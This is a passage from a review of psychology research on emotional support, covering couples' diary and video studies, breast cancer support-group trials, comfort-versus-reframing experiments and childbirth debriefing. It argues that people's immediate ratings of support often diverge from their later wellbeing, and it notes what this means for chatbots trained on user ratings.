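| Feeling secure | −0.21 | +0.09 | −0.14 (borderline) | No clear difference |

Invisible support was harmless only when the provider had made a real effort to understand, and visible support was not linked to sadness when the recipient felt understood. On days when both partners reported support, recipients were sadder and felt less connected and less secure if both rated its responsiveness as low than if at least one rated it as high.

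"My partner understood me" is close to what a developer might ask a user about a chatbot's reply, so these results suggest that immediate ratings carry information about how people feel. But the same person rated their partner and their own mood on the same form at bedtime, and someone in a bad mood may judge everyone more harshly. Maisel and Gable found that mood on one day did not predict how responsive the partner seemed the next, and they adjusted for the previous day's mood. As in the bar exam diaries, though, these checks don't account for a bad mood that began the same day.

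The invisible-support days are better evidence because the provider rated the responsiveness and the recipient rated their own mood. A recipient's bad mood can't directly affect their partner's ratings. It could still affect them indirectly, since it is harder to be patient with someone who is irritable.

The benefit to mood was also modest. Maisel and Gable write that responsive support went with less sadness and anxiety, but they are comparing it with unresponsive support. Compared with days when nobody shared a concern, even highly responsive support did not lower sadness, and recipients who noticed it were still more anxious. This may be a demanding comparison, because on most of those days nothing much had probably gone wrong. The study has no separate group of bad days that people kept to themselves, which would show how they feel without any support. The gain for the relationship was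 clearer, since people whose partners responded well to bad news felt closer to them than on uneventful days.

### Filmed conversations, followed for a year

In *When visibility matters*, Girme, Overall and Simpson (2013) measured need more directly, by asking recipients how upset they were. They also followed people for much longer than the diary researchers had.

Their 61 couples came from a New Zealand university community. On average, the partners were 23 and had been together for just under three years. Each partner chose what they most wanted to change about themselves, and the couple talked about it for five minutes on camera. Three trained coders scored how much visible and invisible emotional support the other partner gave. Visible support included open affection, reassurance and feedback about the recipient's problem. Invisible support included mentioning one's own or someone else's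 similar difficulties, joking about something unrelated and making small gestures such as straightening the recipient's clothes.

Afterwards, recipients rated how distressed they had been during the conversation, how supported they felt and how successfully the conversation had brought about the change they wanted. Every three months for the next year, the researchers telephoned the recipients to ask how much they had changed and how well their efforts had gone. All these ratings and the coders' scores ran from 1 to 7.

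For each extra point of visible support, distressed recipients felt 0.45 points more supported and rated the conversation 0.32 points more successful. Recipients who were not distressed felt about equally supported however much visible support they got, but they rated the conversation 0.28 points less successful for each extra point. Girme and colleagues think that reassuring someone who is calm suggests doubt about whether they can manage, much as Bolger and Amarel concluded about advice before a speech.

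The distress in this study was mild, however. It averaged only 2.5 out of 7, and the "highly distressed" recipients in the analysis were at about 3.8, below the middle of the scale. The results may not apply to somebody in real despair.

Recipients' ratings did not clearly reflect invisible support, whether or not they were distressed. Providers knew they were giving it, since those who gave more also reported giving more support. Each extra point of invisible support was associated with 0.36 points more progress towards the goal over the following year, for calm and distressed recipients alike. The figure for visible support was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it did not clearly depend on how distressed the recipient had been.

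So visible support that fitted a recipient's distress earned better ratings but was not followed by more progress. This is one of the clearest gaps between ratings and later outcomes in research on couples, though there are two reasons for caution. Only 55 couples took part in any of the follow-ups, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit for distressed recipients. Also, reassurance is meant to ease distress, but the telephone interviews covered progress on a goal. A recipient who still hadn't started exercising might have felt much less ashamed about it, and the interviews would not have recorded that.

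Recipients who rated themselves as more supported right after the conversation also made more progress over the year, by 0.19 points for each point of felt support, even after the researchers accounted for invisible support. Someone who had only these ratings could have guessed slightly better than chance who would succeed, but couldn't have learned that stories about other people's struggles were among the things that seemed to help.

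The link between invisible support and progress held after the researchers adjusted for relationship quality and for how often the couple went on discussing the goal, so the couples' general happiness doesn't seem to explain it. But the researchers did not assign anyone to give invisible support. If a recipient's goal was already going fairly well, their partner would have found it easier to chat and joke about it, and the recipient might have made more progress anyway. The recipients also judged their own progress.

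The earlier laboratory study of 85 couples coded subtle support in a similar way and measured mood and confidence just before and after the conversation. Its results were less consistent for emotional support than for practical support. Recipients' anger fell most when observers saw a lot of subtle emotional support but the recipients reported getting little. Anxiety followed this pattern only among men, and subtle emotional support did not raise recipients' confidence in their abilities.

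Even so, some of these recipients felt better straight away, while those in the New Zealand study didn't immediately credit invisible support with helping them. Girme and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the questions asked, because rating how much a conversation helped with a goal requires people to work out what it contributed, and rating their mood doesn't.

The researchers who filmed the 85 couples also tested whether responsiveness explained the effects of subtle support. Their results held after they adjusted for how responsive the recipients thought their partners were. When they adjusted for observers' ratings of responsiveness instead, only the result for anxiety disappeared. Feeling understood and not feeling helped therefore seem to have separate effects, and a rating is likely to reflect feeling understood much better than it reflects not feeling helped.

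The support people need may also depend on their culture. Girme and colleagues cite research in which people of Asian descent benefited more from support that did not refer to their personal troubles. They suggest that open reassurance could harm some people when they are most distressed, the opposite of their findings in New Zealand.

### What cancer patients ask for and what helps them

*Social Support and Adjustment to Cancer* (Helgeson and Cohen, 1996) compared cancer patients' own accounts of what helps with randomised trials of different kinds of support, and found that the accounts did not match the trial results.

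Three studies, with 79, 58 and 55 patients, asked what support people had found helpful or wanted, and emotional support came first in each. Patients welcomed information from doctors and nurses but not from friends and relatives. The 58 women in one study, who were recovering from breast surgery, got more emotional support than any other kind but found it the least adequate. Patients in other studies complained of people who avoided them, played down the illness or insisted on being cheerful. Another researcher compared 100 healthy people with 100 women who had breast cancer. Most of the healthy people said they would try to cheer a patient up, but most of the patients said that "unrelenting optimism" disturbed them.

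In surveys that measured how patients were coping, emotional support had the strongest link with good adjustment, which seemed to match patients' preferences. But most of these surveys measured perceived support at a single point in time, so patients who were coping well may simply have viewed their families more favorably.

The trials mostly compared discussion groups with education groups. In discussion groups, patients shared feelings and experiences, which was meant to provide emotional support. In education groups, they learned about the disease and how to manage it. One trial randomly assigned 41 patients to six weekly sessions of either coping skills or open discussion, or to no group. Distress fell in the education group, stayed the same in the discussion group and rose among patients with no group. A judge who listened to recorded interviews without knowing the patients' groups rated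 the education patients as better adjusted than the others, and saw no difference between the discussion patients and those with no group. In another trial, a programme that combined coping skills with discussion did better than discussion alone.

Helgeson and Cohen considered this strongly suggestive but not conclusive. The trials were small, the discussion groups varied a great deal, and a 1995 meta-analysis that covered more kinds of psychological help found no difference between them. Only two discussion groups showed benefits, and both lasted a year. In one of these, mood did not improve until the twelfth month, when only half the patients were left, mostly because the others had died.

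Helgeson, Cohen and their colleagues then ran a much larger trial, reported in *Education and peer discussion group interventions and adjustment to breast cancer* (1999). They randomly assigned 312 women in Pittsburgh, about three months after diagnosis, to education groups (79 women), peer discussion groups (74), both (82) or neither (77). Groups of 8 to 12 women met once a week for eight weeks. In the education groups, health professionals talked about the side effects of chemotherapy, nutrition, body image, sexual functioning and follow-up care. An oncology nurse and an oncology social worker led the discussion groups, partly to stop misinformation from spreading.

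Women in the education groups were better adjusted when the sessions ended and six months later. Peer discussion brought no benefit on average. The researchers followed the women for an average of 40 months and kept in touch with 83% of them. In *Support groups show mixed results*, a news report on the trial, Helgeson says education brought better physical function and psychological benefits that "seemed to hold over time".

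Helgeson and colleagues (2000), in *Group support interventions for women with breast cancer*, examined the large differences between women that the average for peer discussion had hidden. Women with little support at home benefited from the discussion groups, while women who already had strong support were worse off for attending. CancerNetwork's *Emotional Support Groups Produce Mixed Results For Breast Cancer Patients* reports a similar pattern for relationships with doctors, in which women who got on well with their oncologist saw no benefit or some harm.

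The 1996 review had already suggested how a discussion group could do harm. Patients meet sicker people they wouldn't have chosen to compare themselves with, and they may feel lonelier if they find that the others don't share their feelings. A woman with nobody to talk to may find the group worthwhile despite this, but a woman whose husband listens to her every evening gains little from being heard by strangers and still hears the frightening stories. This is a simple case of matching support to need, because the same sessions helped the women who lacked emotional support and harmed those who had it. This finding is less certain than the main result because each comparison uses only part of the sample, but the study randomised the groups and measured outcomes over months, which is rare in research on matching.

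The support cancer patients value depends on who gives it, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that they ask for comfort when they really need information. In the study of 55 patients, people valued emotional support most from a spouse, relative or friend, and information most from a doctor. The education groups gave patients information from professionals, which is roughly what they had asked for. The discussion groups gave them emotional support from strangers, though they mainly wanted it from family and friends. Patients' preferences were a fairly good guide once the source was taken into account, but a bad one for anyone who asked only "What kind of support is most helpful?" and built a programme around the most common answer.

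The trial also did not test whether ratings mislead, which would have required comparing each woman's opinion of her group with how she was doing later. Later research on breast cancer has been more favorable to peer support. Among women who went to at least one meeting, peer support was followed by fewer depressive symptoms and a stronger sense of purpose, although the effects had disappeared by the last follow-up.

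### People who don't want cheering up

Two people equally upset about the same problem may still need different replies because they see themselves differently. In six experiments, the psychologist Denise Marigold and colleagues (2014) compared how people with high and low self-esteem responded to two ways of talking about a setback. The experiments involved about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to Truthdig's *Don’t Try to Cheer Me Up, Man*.

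The researchers called one of these positive reframing. Pacific Standard's *Your Gloomy Friends Don’t Want Cheering Up* describes it as telling people that the event would help them grow, that things were very likely to improve or that the problem was minor. A summary from the Association for Psychological Science gives the example "at least you learned something". This is a narrow and rather breezy kind of reframing. Reframing can also mean telling the person with the silent friend that they don't yet know why she has gone quiet, which doesn't promise a happy ending or make light of the situation.

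The other way was negative validation, as in "you must have had a hard time dealing with that". This is mostly comfort, but the definition also covers telling people that their actions, as well as their feelings, were appropriate, which comes close to endorsement.

The University of Waterloo's *Not everyone wants cheering up, new study suggests* reports that people with low self-esteem tended to reject positive reframing and usually preferred negative validation. According to Marigold, they want those close to them to see them as they see themselves, so praise and optimism feel like a failure to understand. The researchers found no evidence that positive reframing helped them. Friends who tried to cheer them up often felt worse about themselves afterward and thought the conversation had gone badly.

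In these experiments, the support people disliked also failed to help them, so their reactions were a good guide to what to avoid. Their reactions are less useful for choosing what to do instead, because people may prefer negative validation without being better off for it a month later. For example, someone who believes that friends always leave them may be grateful to hear that their despair makes sense, and still believe that friends always leave.

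Some evidence also suggests that people with low self-esteem can benefit from a message they would normally brush off. Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007), in *More than words*, studied people who had received a compliment from their romantic partner. Those with low self-esteem usually got little from it. But when the researchers asked them to describe what the compliment meant and why it was significant, they felt as good about it as people with high self-esteem did. Two weeks later, the benefits still showed in their own reports about the relationship and in their partners' reports of how they behaved. This suggests that a cool first reaction can depend as much on how the provider phrases a message as on whether the message could help. But a compliment is easier to accept than "it's not so bad", so the study doesn't show that positive reframing would work.

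The timing of a rating may matter too. Research on self-verification, the wish to have others confirm one's view of oneself, suggests that people who think badly of themselves may like praise at first, but that this liking can fade quickly once they compare the praise with what they believe about themselves. If so, a user who gives praise a thumbs-up within seconds might no longer like it by the evening.

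### Ratings, outcomes and unspoken wishes

How well support matches a person's need predicts their rating of it fairly well. Distressed people gave better ratings when they got open reassurance, calm people gave worse ones, and people with low self-esteem turned down cheerfulness that others might have welcomed. Users' ratings are therefore useful for learning when people want comfort. There is less evidence that matching support to need predicts later outcomes, and it depends heavily on the breast cancer trial, where the women who benefited from peer discussion were those who lacked support elsewhere. Matching support to the type of problem had only a limited effect on ratings, and its effect on health, which is what Cutrona's model is about, has been tested too little to judge.

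None of these researchers asked people what support they wanted, randomly gave some of them that and others something else, and followed both groups, so their findings don't show whether people benefit from getting the support they say they want. Many people also never say what they want. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes people who plainly want support but don't say what is wrong or ask for help. This is more common among people with low self-esteem, who fear rejection if they ask openly. It tends to backfire, because partners find it frustrating and may withdraw.

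In *Too stressed to help* (2024), a diary study of married couples, husbands with more chronic stress judged their partner's need for support less accurately. Even when husbands noticed that their partner wanted support, they were less likely to give it on days when they had troubles of their own. A chatbot has no such troubles to distract it, but it can't see that someone has gone quiet at dinner. If a user asks only for help wording a message and doesn't mention crying, the chatbot has little besides that request to go on.

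## Experiments on sharing distress: comfort versus reframing

In the couples research, partners mostly chose how to respond, but in a few experiments researchers randomly assigned people to receive comfort or reframing. Many of these experiments draw on the work of Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium. In *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations*, Rimé, Paez and colleagues report that people share 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences with others, and that many expect just talking about an emotion to make it go away. Rimé's studies found no sign that it does, though people who had talked often said it had done them good. Rimé's explanation is that listeners mostly offer comfort, which brings relief, while recovery requires seeing the event differently.

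### A distressing film, seen twice

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this explanation with 89 psychology students, who each brought a close friend, partner or sibling. The guest sat alone and watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film showing two teenage survivors of child prostitution, cruelty to animals in livestock markets, and scenes from Nazi concentration camps. Meanwhile, the student read instructions on how to behave in a five-to-ten-minute conversation about the film.

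All the students asked the same questions, such as which part was the most shocking, but their instructions differed in two ways. Half had to offer comfort by listening and expressing sympathy and understanding, while the other half had to stay detached. Within each half, some students also had to reframe the film by pointing out that the pictures had done some good, such as getting the cattle markets closed, and that people also develop vaccines and help the homeless. The rest gave no opinion about the film. This made four groups of 22 or 23 pairs each.

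The guests then rated how upset the film had made them, their mood, how close they felt to the student and how lonely they felt. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched the film again and rated the same things again. They also rated how much the conversation had benefited them. The table shows the average for each group.

| Measure | Comfort and reframing | Comfort only | Reframing only | Neither |
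|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, after the conversation (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset by the film, second viewing (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to the student, after the conversation (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Loneliness, after the conversation (20–100) | 29.78 | 31.45 | 35.05 | 35.13 |
| Benefit of the conversation, rated after the second viewing (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

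Reframing made the film less upsetting both times. At the second viewing, guests who had heard the reframing averaged 5.70, compared with 7.08 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The reframing group also reported less negative mood and had a more positive view of human nature.

Comfort made guests feel closer to the student and less lonely, but both effects were gone two days later. Comfort did not make the film less upsetting at either viewing. Right after the conversation, comforted guests were more upset than the others (7.01 versus 6.23), perhaps because a sympathetic listener encouraged them to dwell on what they had seen.

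For the benefit ratings, guests judged whether the conversation had made them feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Comforted guests gave slightly higher ratings (4.51 against 3.96), though the difference fell short of statistical significance. Reframing had no significant effect on these ratings, even though only reframing had changed guests' perspective or reduced their distress. The study is therefore better evidence that people failed to credit reframing than that they preferred comfort. Guests gave these ratings two days after the conversation, following a second viewing.

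The reframing in this experiment was unusually easy to accept because it was largely good news. Learning that the cattle markets had closed gave guests a factual reason to find the pictures less upsetting the second time. The person whose friend has stopped answering can't be given news like that, because nobody knows why the friend stopped.

The "reframing only" group also got some comfort, because even the students who were supposed to show no empathy were told to insist that the guest's feelings were normal and legitimate. The check on whether students followed their instructions was their own rating, which averaged 5.83 out of 7, so what they actually said is uncertain. The experiment also had no group that saw the film twice without talking to anyone, so it can't show how much the distress would have faded by itself.

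In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Stephen Lepore and colleagues, which Nils and Rimé describe, people who had seen an upsetting film talked to a supportive listener, talked to a listener who challenged their view of it, talked alone or didn't talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who hadn't talked. But in another earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues, people who had talked about a film were less stressed when they saw it again than people who had only watched it. So reframing may not always be necessary for recovery, at least from something as mild as a film.

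### Replies to people's own stories

In a study closer to real life, Batenburg and Das had 115 people, mostly students, write for 15 minutes about a stressful event of their own. About half wrote about their deepest emotions. The others reframed the event themselves by writing about its consequences, the opportunities it offered and their positive thoughts about it. Each person then saw either no reply or an on-screen reply supposedly from another participant. The researchers had actually written one comforting reply and one reframing reply in advance, and used the same two throughout.

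The comforting reply said that the experience must have been intense and that the person replying had been through something similar. The reframing reply expressed admiration for how the writer had dealt with the situation and said that the writer would be better able to handle it next time. Batenburg and Das expected comfort to work best for people who had just expressed their emotions, and reframing for people who were already rethinking the event.

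Among the 54 people who had written about their emotions, negative emotion averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale after the reframing reply, 2.35 after the comforting reply and 2.19 after no reply. The difference between comfort and no reply was not significant. Headaches and similar symptoms followed the same pattern. Neither reply helped the 61 people who had reframed the event in their own writing, perhaps because they reported less negative emotion on average.

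People rated the two replies about equally appropriate, pleasant and supportive, averaging 3.21 out of 5 for comfort and 3.17 for reframing. The ratings were almost unrelated to how distressed people were (a correlation of .09). A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore not have learned which reply left people less distressed.

The main finding comes from only about 18 people per reply, and it fell just short of statistical significance after an adjustment for how serious people's problems were. The experiment used only one text for each kind of reply, so the results may also reflect the particular wording. The reframing reply contained praise, which could cheer people up without changing how they saw the event. The comforting reply came from a stranger who claimed to understand how the writer felt, which some people may have found hard to believe.

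Batenburg and Das measured distress only once, soon after the reply, so their experiment tests immediate relief. In Rimé's account, comfort should provide this relief, but here it provided none, and in the film experiment it left people more upset at first. In both experiments, the benefits of comfort were mostly social, such as feeling closer to the person who gave it. People may describe this as feeling better, and it may matter more to a lonely person than a small change in sadness.

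### The support people say they want

Pauw, Sauter and colleagues (2018), in *Sense or sensibility?*, examined whether people want the support that would help them most. They first asked 280 people to remember telling someone about an emotional event. People thought the conversation had been more beneficial if they had received comfort and, to a lesser extent, if they had gained a new perspective. This held for anger, sadness, worry and regret.

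In the main experiments, people imagined a bad situation and rated four replies from a friend. One offered comfort, one offered reframing, and two combined them in different orders. The first experiment had 276 participants, and the second had 187 and used new situations and replies. In both, people liked reframing alone least.

People's preferences depended heavily on the emotion, however. Those imagining anger or sadness strongly disliked reframing on its own. In the second experiment, people imagining worry, such as about an odd-looking birthmark that might be cancer, preferred replies with some reframing to comfort alone. People imagining regret preferred comfort followed by reframing to comfort alone in the first experiment, but valued all four replies about equally in the second. Angry people are usually sure who is to blame, but the researchers suggest that worried and regretful people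 are less certain how to see their situation and so welcome another view more.

Participants probably disliked reframing partly because of the particular replies they were shown. In the second experiment, the sad situation was a friend's suicide, and the reframing reply began "At least you know that this is what she wanted." Few people would welcome this from a friend, so a low rating for it is weak evidence about gentler reframing. Participants also rated imagined support, and nobody measured whether any of it would have helped.

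*How to Improve Others' Emotions* (Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis, 2023) reports that people in a study by Shu and colleagues (2021) considered written advice to reframe less helpful for anxiety than for sadness. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that worried people want reframing and sad people don't. The wording and the particular problem may matter as much as the emotion.

People seem to reward comfort outside the laboratory too. Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues (2019), in *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion*, cite an analysis of more than 8,000 Twitter users. Users who offered reassurance or comfort gained more followers, while the opposite was true of those who tried to change how others saw things. Gaining followers is a kind of public rating, though people follow accounts for many reasons besides the help they give.

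### What listeners think people want

A listener may misread a request for another perspective and offer comfort instead. *I hear you (not)* (2018), by the same research group, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 187 people described a personal worry to a camera as though on a video call with a friend. The researchers told some to seek comfort and others to seek a different perspective. Those seeking comfort used more emotion words. Those seeking a different perspective talked more about the situation, for example by calling it unfair or unexpected, and more often asked what the friend thought. But the instructions did not change how much people wanted comfort, which was high in every group.

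The other two experiments tested whether listeners notice these differences. People read short stories about being laid off or discovering that a boyfriend had cheated, and judged what support the narrator wanted. Readers thought the narrator mainly wanted comfort, whether the stories emphasised emotions or judgments about the situation. The last experiment, with 224 readers, used milder stories and added a version in which the narrator asked three times for the listener's own experience, feelings and thoughts. Even in that version, readers did not think the narrator wanted reframing significantly more than in the others.

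Most people want comfort, so assuming that they do is usually safe and mainly fails the minority who want something else. The requests in the stories could also have been clearer. None of the narrators said outright that they wanted help seeing the situation differently, and somebody who asks "what do you think?" may be hoping for agreement.

Listeners do better in real conversations. Pauw, Sauter and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, studied pairs in which one person told the other about something upsetting. According to Simply Psychology's summary, *Dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation*, 104 pairs of strangers talked for eight minutes and then watched the recording in 20-second pieces. For each piece, the person with the problem rated how much comfort and reframing they had wanted, and the listener rated how much of each they had given. When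 people wanted more of either, listeners tended to give more of it.

However, when people's emotions were stronger, they wanted more reframing as well as more comfort, while listeners gave less reframing. The researchers had expected them to want less reframing. Listeners who judged the other person's emotions accurately gave comfort that better matched what the person wanted, but they were no better at knowing when to reframe. People reported these wishes afterwards, while watching themselves. They were probably calmer by then, so they may have overestimated how much they had wanted another perspective at the time.

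### Why people resist reframing at first

Rimé's account of timing starts from the idea that an event upsets someone because it conflicts with what they wanted or expected. The memory stays painful as long as the person holds on to the goal the event blocked, the beliefs it contradicted, and their first interpretation of what happened. The person with the silent friend might still want to keep the friendship, believe that close friends don't vanish without a word, and think the friend no longer cares. Whenever they remember the silence, they interpret it the same way and feel hurt again.

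Comfort relieves the insecurity and loneliness that come with distress, and people easily mistake this for recovery. Rimé expects the relief to fade within hours, after which the memory hurts again and the person wants to talk again. To recover, they have to give up a goal, revise a belief or find another interpretation of what happened, and comfort leaves all three as they were.

People are least willing to reframe an upsetting event soon after it happens, when they still hope to get what they wanted and are sure they understand it. Yet this is when they talk about it most. Listeners make reframing even less likely, because the more intense a story is, the less they say and the more they touch or hug the person telling it. Nils and Rimé therefore suggest offering comfort first and reframing later, when the person is more open to it.

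A study in the 2019 review is consistent with the idea that the need to talk renews itself. It followed women who had described a distressing experience, and more than half were still talking about it three and six months later. How much they talked at one point predicted how much they talked at the next (.34, then .61), but how far they had recovered barely did (−.10, then .01). Rimé and colleagues interpret this as co-rumination, in which people repeatedly go over a problem and the feelings it causes. Friends who do this tend to be closer but also to have more depressive symptoms. But the women who kept talking may simply have been more talkative, which would produce similar numbers.

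The experiments on reframing give only weak support to the advice to wait before offering it. In the film study, reframing worked within minutes, when people should have resisted it if that advice is right. This may be because a film doesn't block the viewer's own goals, but if so, the experiment can't show what happens when people are upset about something in their own lives. In Batenburg and Das's study, nearly half of the events had happened about two years earlier or more, so many of the writers had had time to become open to another view. None of these experiments randomly varied how long people waited before hearing a reframing reply, so the idea that it works better later is plausible but untested.

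### Reframing in ordinary conversations

Reframing might fail outside the laboratory because it sounds dismissive. Someone who hears "it may have nothing to do with you" an hour after learning about the birthday dinner could reasonably feel that the other person doesn't want to hear about it. A study by Jurkiewicz and colleagues gives some evidence against this worry. They put 121 pairs of students who were strangers on video calls. One student in each pair talked for six minutes about something stressful in their life, such as poor grades, a break-up or money trouble, and the other tried to help.

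When listeners reported using more reframing, the people they were helping felt better, gave them more credit for the improvement, and saw them as more caring and understanding. The links were similar when trained observers scored the reframing from recordings. Listeners who were more accepting of the other person's feelings, which is close to comforting them, were also seen as more caring and understanding, but acceptance had no direct link with feeling better.

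The results may differ from those for the imagined replies because of what counted as reframing. In one example, a listener told a student retaking a class that they now knew what to expect, which addresses the student's own problem. The researchers classed remarks such as "You'll get over it" as suppression, meaning attempts to stop people expressing their feelings, even though such remarks can sound positive. People found listeners who used more suppression less responsive.

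In these conversations, unlike in Batenburg and Das's experiment, ratings were related to how much listeners used reframing. The researchers had tried to assign listeners different goals, but the instructions had no effect on what listeners did, so the study was correlational. Some problems are easier to reframe than others, and a student worried about a first job may get more reframing, and feel better afterwards, than one whose parent is dying. However, listeners used more reframing with people who generally felt less positive, which makes it less likely that the happiest people simply got more of it.

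Providers themselves, however, rate comfort above reframing. *More Validation, Less Reappraisal* combines two studies in which 131 people in Germany and 219 in the United States reported on more than 6,000 of their daily interactions in total. They judged that validating and soothing others worked best, while reframing had inconsistent results. But only the providers gave ratings, and they can see a person's gratitude more easily than how that person feels the next day. If comfort produces gratitude and closeness, we would expect providers to rate it highly whether or not it also helps people recover.

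### Comfort and reframing together

Providers can combine comfort and reframing. In the film experiment, guests who got both felt about as close to the student as those who got only comfort, and found the second viewing less upsetting (6.09 against 7.15). They also gave the conversation the highest average rating for benefit. Distress was lowest in the group that got only reframing, but the analysis showed no sign that comfort made reframing less effective. The published averages show no increase in loneliness from reframing, although the 2019 review reports one for this experiment.

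The evidence on whether comfort or reframing should come first is weaker. In the first of the 2018 experiments on imagined replies, people slightly preferred comfort followed by reframing to the reverse order, but this preference came mostly from one story, about a day when everything went wrong. The second experiment, which left that story out, found no overall effect of order. People mainly wanted the reply to contain some comfort. Both messages came in a single reply, so the experiments provide little evidence about comforting someone first and reframing the problem a week later.

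Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, tested the combination of comfort and reframing with an AI. They asked 1,208 full-time US workers to describe something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot offered everyone reframing, such as the suggestion that a colleague might have personal problems. With about half of them, it also named their emotion, called it understandable and said that it shared the feeling. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert called Emily Carter.

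Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, adding comfort raised ratings of how well the conversation helped them manage their anger, from 3.45 to 3.82 out of 7. Their anger also fell more, by 1.18 points instead of 0.92 on a seven-point scale. Training on these ratings would therefore have favored the version that gave people more relief. The effect was small, though, and a broader measure of negative mood showed no clear benefit.

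Believing that the partner was human had a similar effect. With reframing alone, anger fell by 1.24 points for people who thought they were talking to Emily Carter, although the same chatbot wrote the replies. People may really calm down more when they think a person cares about them. Or they may report less anger because they think better of the conversation, which would make the anger score partly another rating of the partner. The comparison between the human and AI labels is less reliable than the one between the two AI versions, because the researchers excluded 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was real.

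The experiment had no group that got comfort without reframing, so it can't show whether reframing added anything to comfort. The researchers also measured anger only before and right after the conversation. People who felt calmer may have accepted another view of their colleague, or they may have enjoyed having someone share their anger and been just as angry when they next saw the colleague.

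## Debriefing trials and comforting messages: how closely ratings follow relief

Emmanuelle Zech, a colleague of Rimé's at Louvain, surveyed 1,024 members of the public and found that 89% agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief, while almost nobody disagreed. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) describes the survey and the studies in which Rimé's group looked for this effect and did not find it. In most of these studies, people reported how strongly an event had affected them at the time, how much they had talked about it, and how strongly the memory affected them now. Those who had talked more had generally not recovered more. Memories kept secret were also no more upsetting than memories people had shared.

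People may talk most about the events that are hardest to get over, which could hide a real benefit of talking. To rule this out, researchers have to decide who talks and who doesn't.

### Talking that felt useful

Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, did this in two experiments. In the first, the same interviewer spoke with every participant. One group talked for 20 minutes about the most upsetting event of their lives, concentrating on their feelings. A second group concentrated on the facts of such an event, and a control group talked about something trivial. The researchers measured the event's emotional impact before the interview, right after it, a week later and two months later.

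The impact fell over time in all three groups, but no further for people who had talked about their feelings. According to Zech's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of the Communication of Emotional Experiences* (2000), talking did not improve their physical health or general well-being either. But at the two-month follow-up, they rated the session more meaningful and more interesting than the other two groups did.

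In the second experiment, 278 psychology students each worked with two volunteers who had not yet got over a recent bad event. One volunteer talked about that event for half an hour. The other talked about a different upsetting event, talked about trivial things or had no conversation at all. Three days later, the impact of the original event had fallen by about the same amount in all four groups. Yet the volunteers who had talked about either upsetting event rated the session as more useful, more relieving, more comforting and more helpful for putting their thoughts in order.

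People who had talked about a different event also gave these higher ratings. They may have been rating how much the session helped them with that other event, since the questions were about taking part in general. But the ratings clearly depended on having had an emotional conversation, and the people who had one showed no more recovery from the event they had come in with.

The volunteers had good reason to believe the session had worked. Most felt better three days later, and nearly everyone expects talking to have this effect. Only the researchers could see that people who hadn't talked had improved just as much.

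Some of the ratings may also have been accurate. Feeling comforted is a benefit in itself, and a person can understand an event better without finding it less painful. In the experiments, people talked to an interviewer who followed detailed instructions, and a friend who offered comfort or another way of seeing the event might have helped more. A single half-hour conversation may also not be enough to change how someone feels about the worst thing that ever happened to them.

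### Debriefing after a difficult birth

Hospitals have offered patients talking sessions based on the same belief. Psychological debriefing began as a way to prevent lasting harm after traumatic events. *Stress debriefing after childbirth*, which reports a 2003 Australian trial, describes the structured version as a single short session that encourages people to express their reactions and treats those reactions as normal. By 2000, more than a third of the health trusts that answered a survey in England and Wales had formal arrangements for debriefing women after childbirth.

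Small, Lumley and colleagues (2000), in *Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression*, tested a less structured version at a large maternity hospital in Melbourne. They recruited 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum extraction, all of which carry a higher risk of depression. Before they went home, half were offered up to an hour with an experienced midwife to talk about whatever concerned them about the birth. The other half had a brief visit from the midwife. Both groups received a pamphlet on where mothers could find help.

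Six months later, 917 of the women returned a questionnaire. Among those in the debriefing group who gave an opinion of the session, 43% called it very helpful, 51% helpful and 6% unhelpful. The results of the comparison with standard care were quite different from these ratings.

| Six months after the birth | Debriefing | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Probably depressed, by questionnaire score | 17% | 14% |
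| Said depression had been a problem since the birth | 28% | 22% |
| Emotional role functioning (higher is better) | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Very happy with their hospital care | 29% | 28% |

Emotional role functioning describes how much emotional problems interfere with work and everyday activities. Of these differences, only the one on this scale was statistically significant, and the researchers tested eight health scales, so it could easily be a chance result. The odds of depression were 1.24 times as high with debriefing, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.87 to 1.77 times, a range that runs from a small benefit to a substantial harm. The researchers had hoped that debriefing would cut the depression rate by a third, and these results make a benefit that large very unlikely.

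The possible harm did not last. Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006), in *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, wrote to the women again four to six years after the births and found no difference in health between the groups, though only 51% replied. They also counted six randomised trials of debriefing or counselling after childbirth, four of which had found no benefit. The two that had found a benefit were the smallest, and both had unusually high rates of depression among the women who got standard care.

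The women rated the session at six months, in the same questionnaire that measured their depression. They knew how those months had gone, and 94% still said the session had helped. Asking people later is therefore not enough to fix the problem, because a woman who was well at six months could not know that she would probably have been well without the midwife's visit.

The women who rated the sessions helpful may have meant something other than protection against depression. A woman who had an emergency caesarean, for example, might have been glad to learn why the doctors operated. The trial's results are consistent with that, but they show that a hospital would have been wrong to take the 94% as evidence of better mental health, which was the purpose of the sessions.

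When ratings are this high, we can also learn little from the differences between them. Small and colleagues did not report whether the women who found the session most helpful were less depressed than the rest, so we can't tell from the trial whether the women who benefited gave higher ratings than those who didn't. The trial does show that a session can get a high average rating when its average benefit is about zero.

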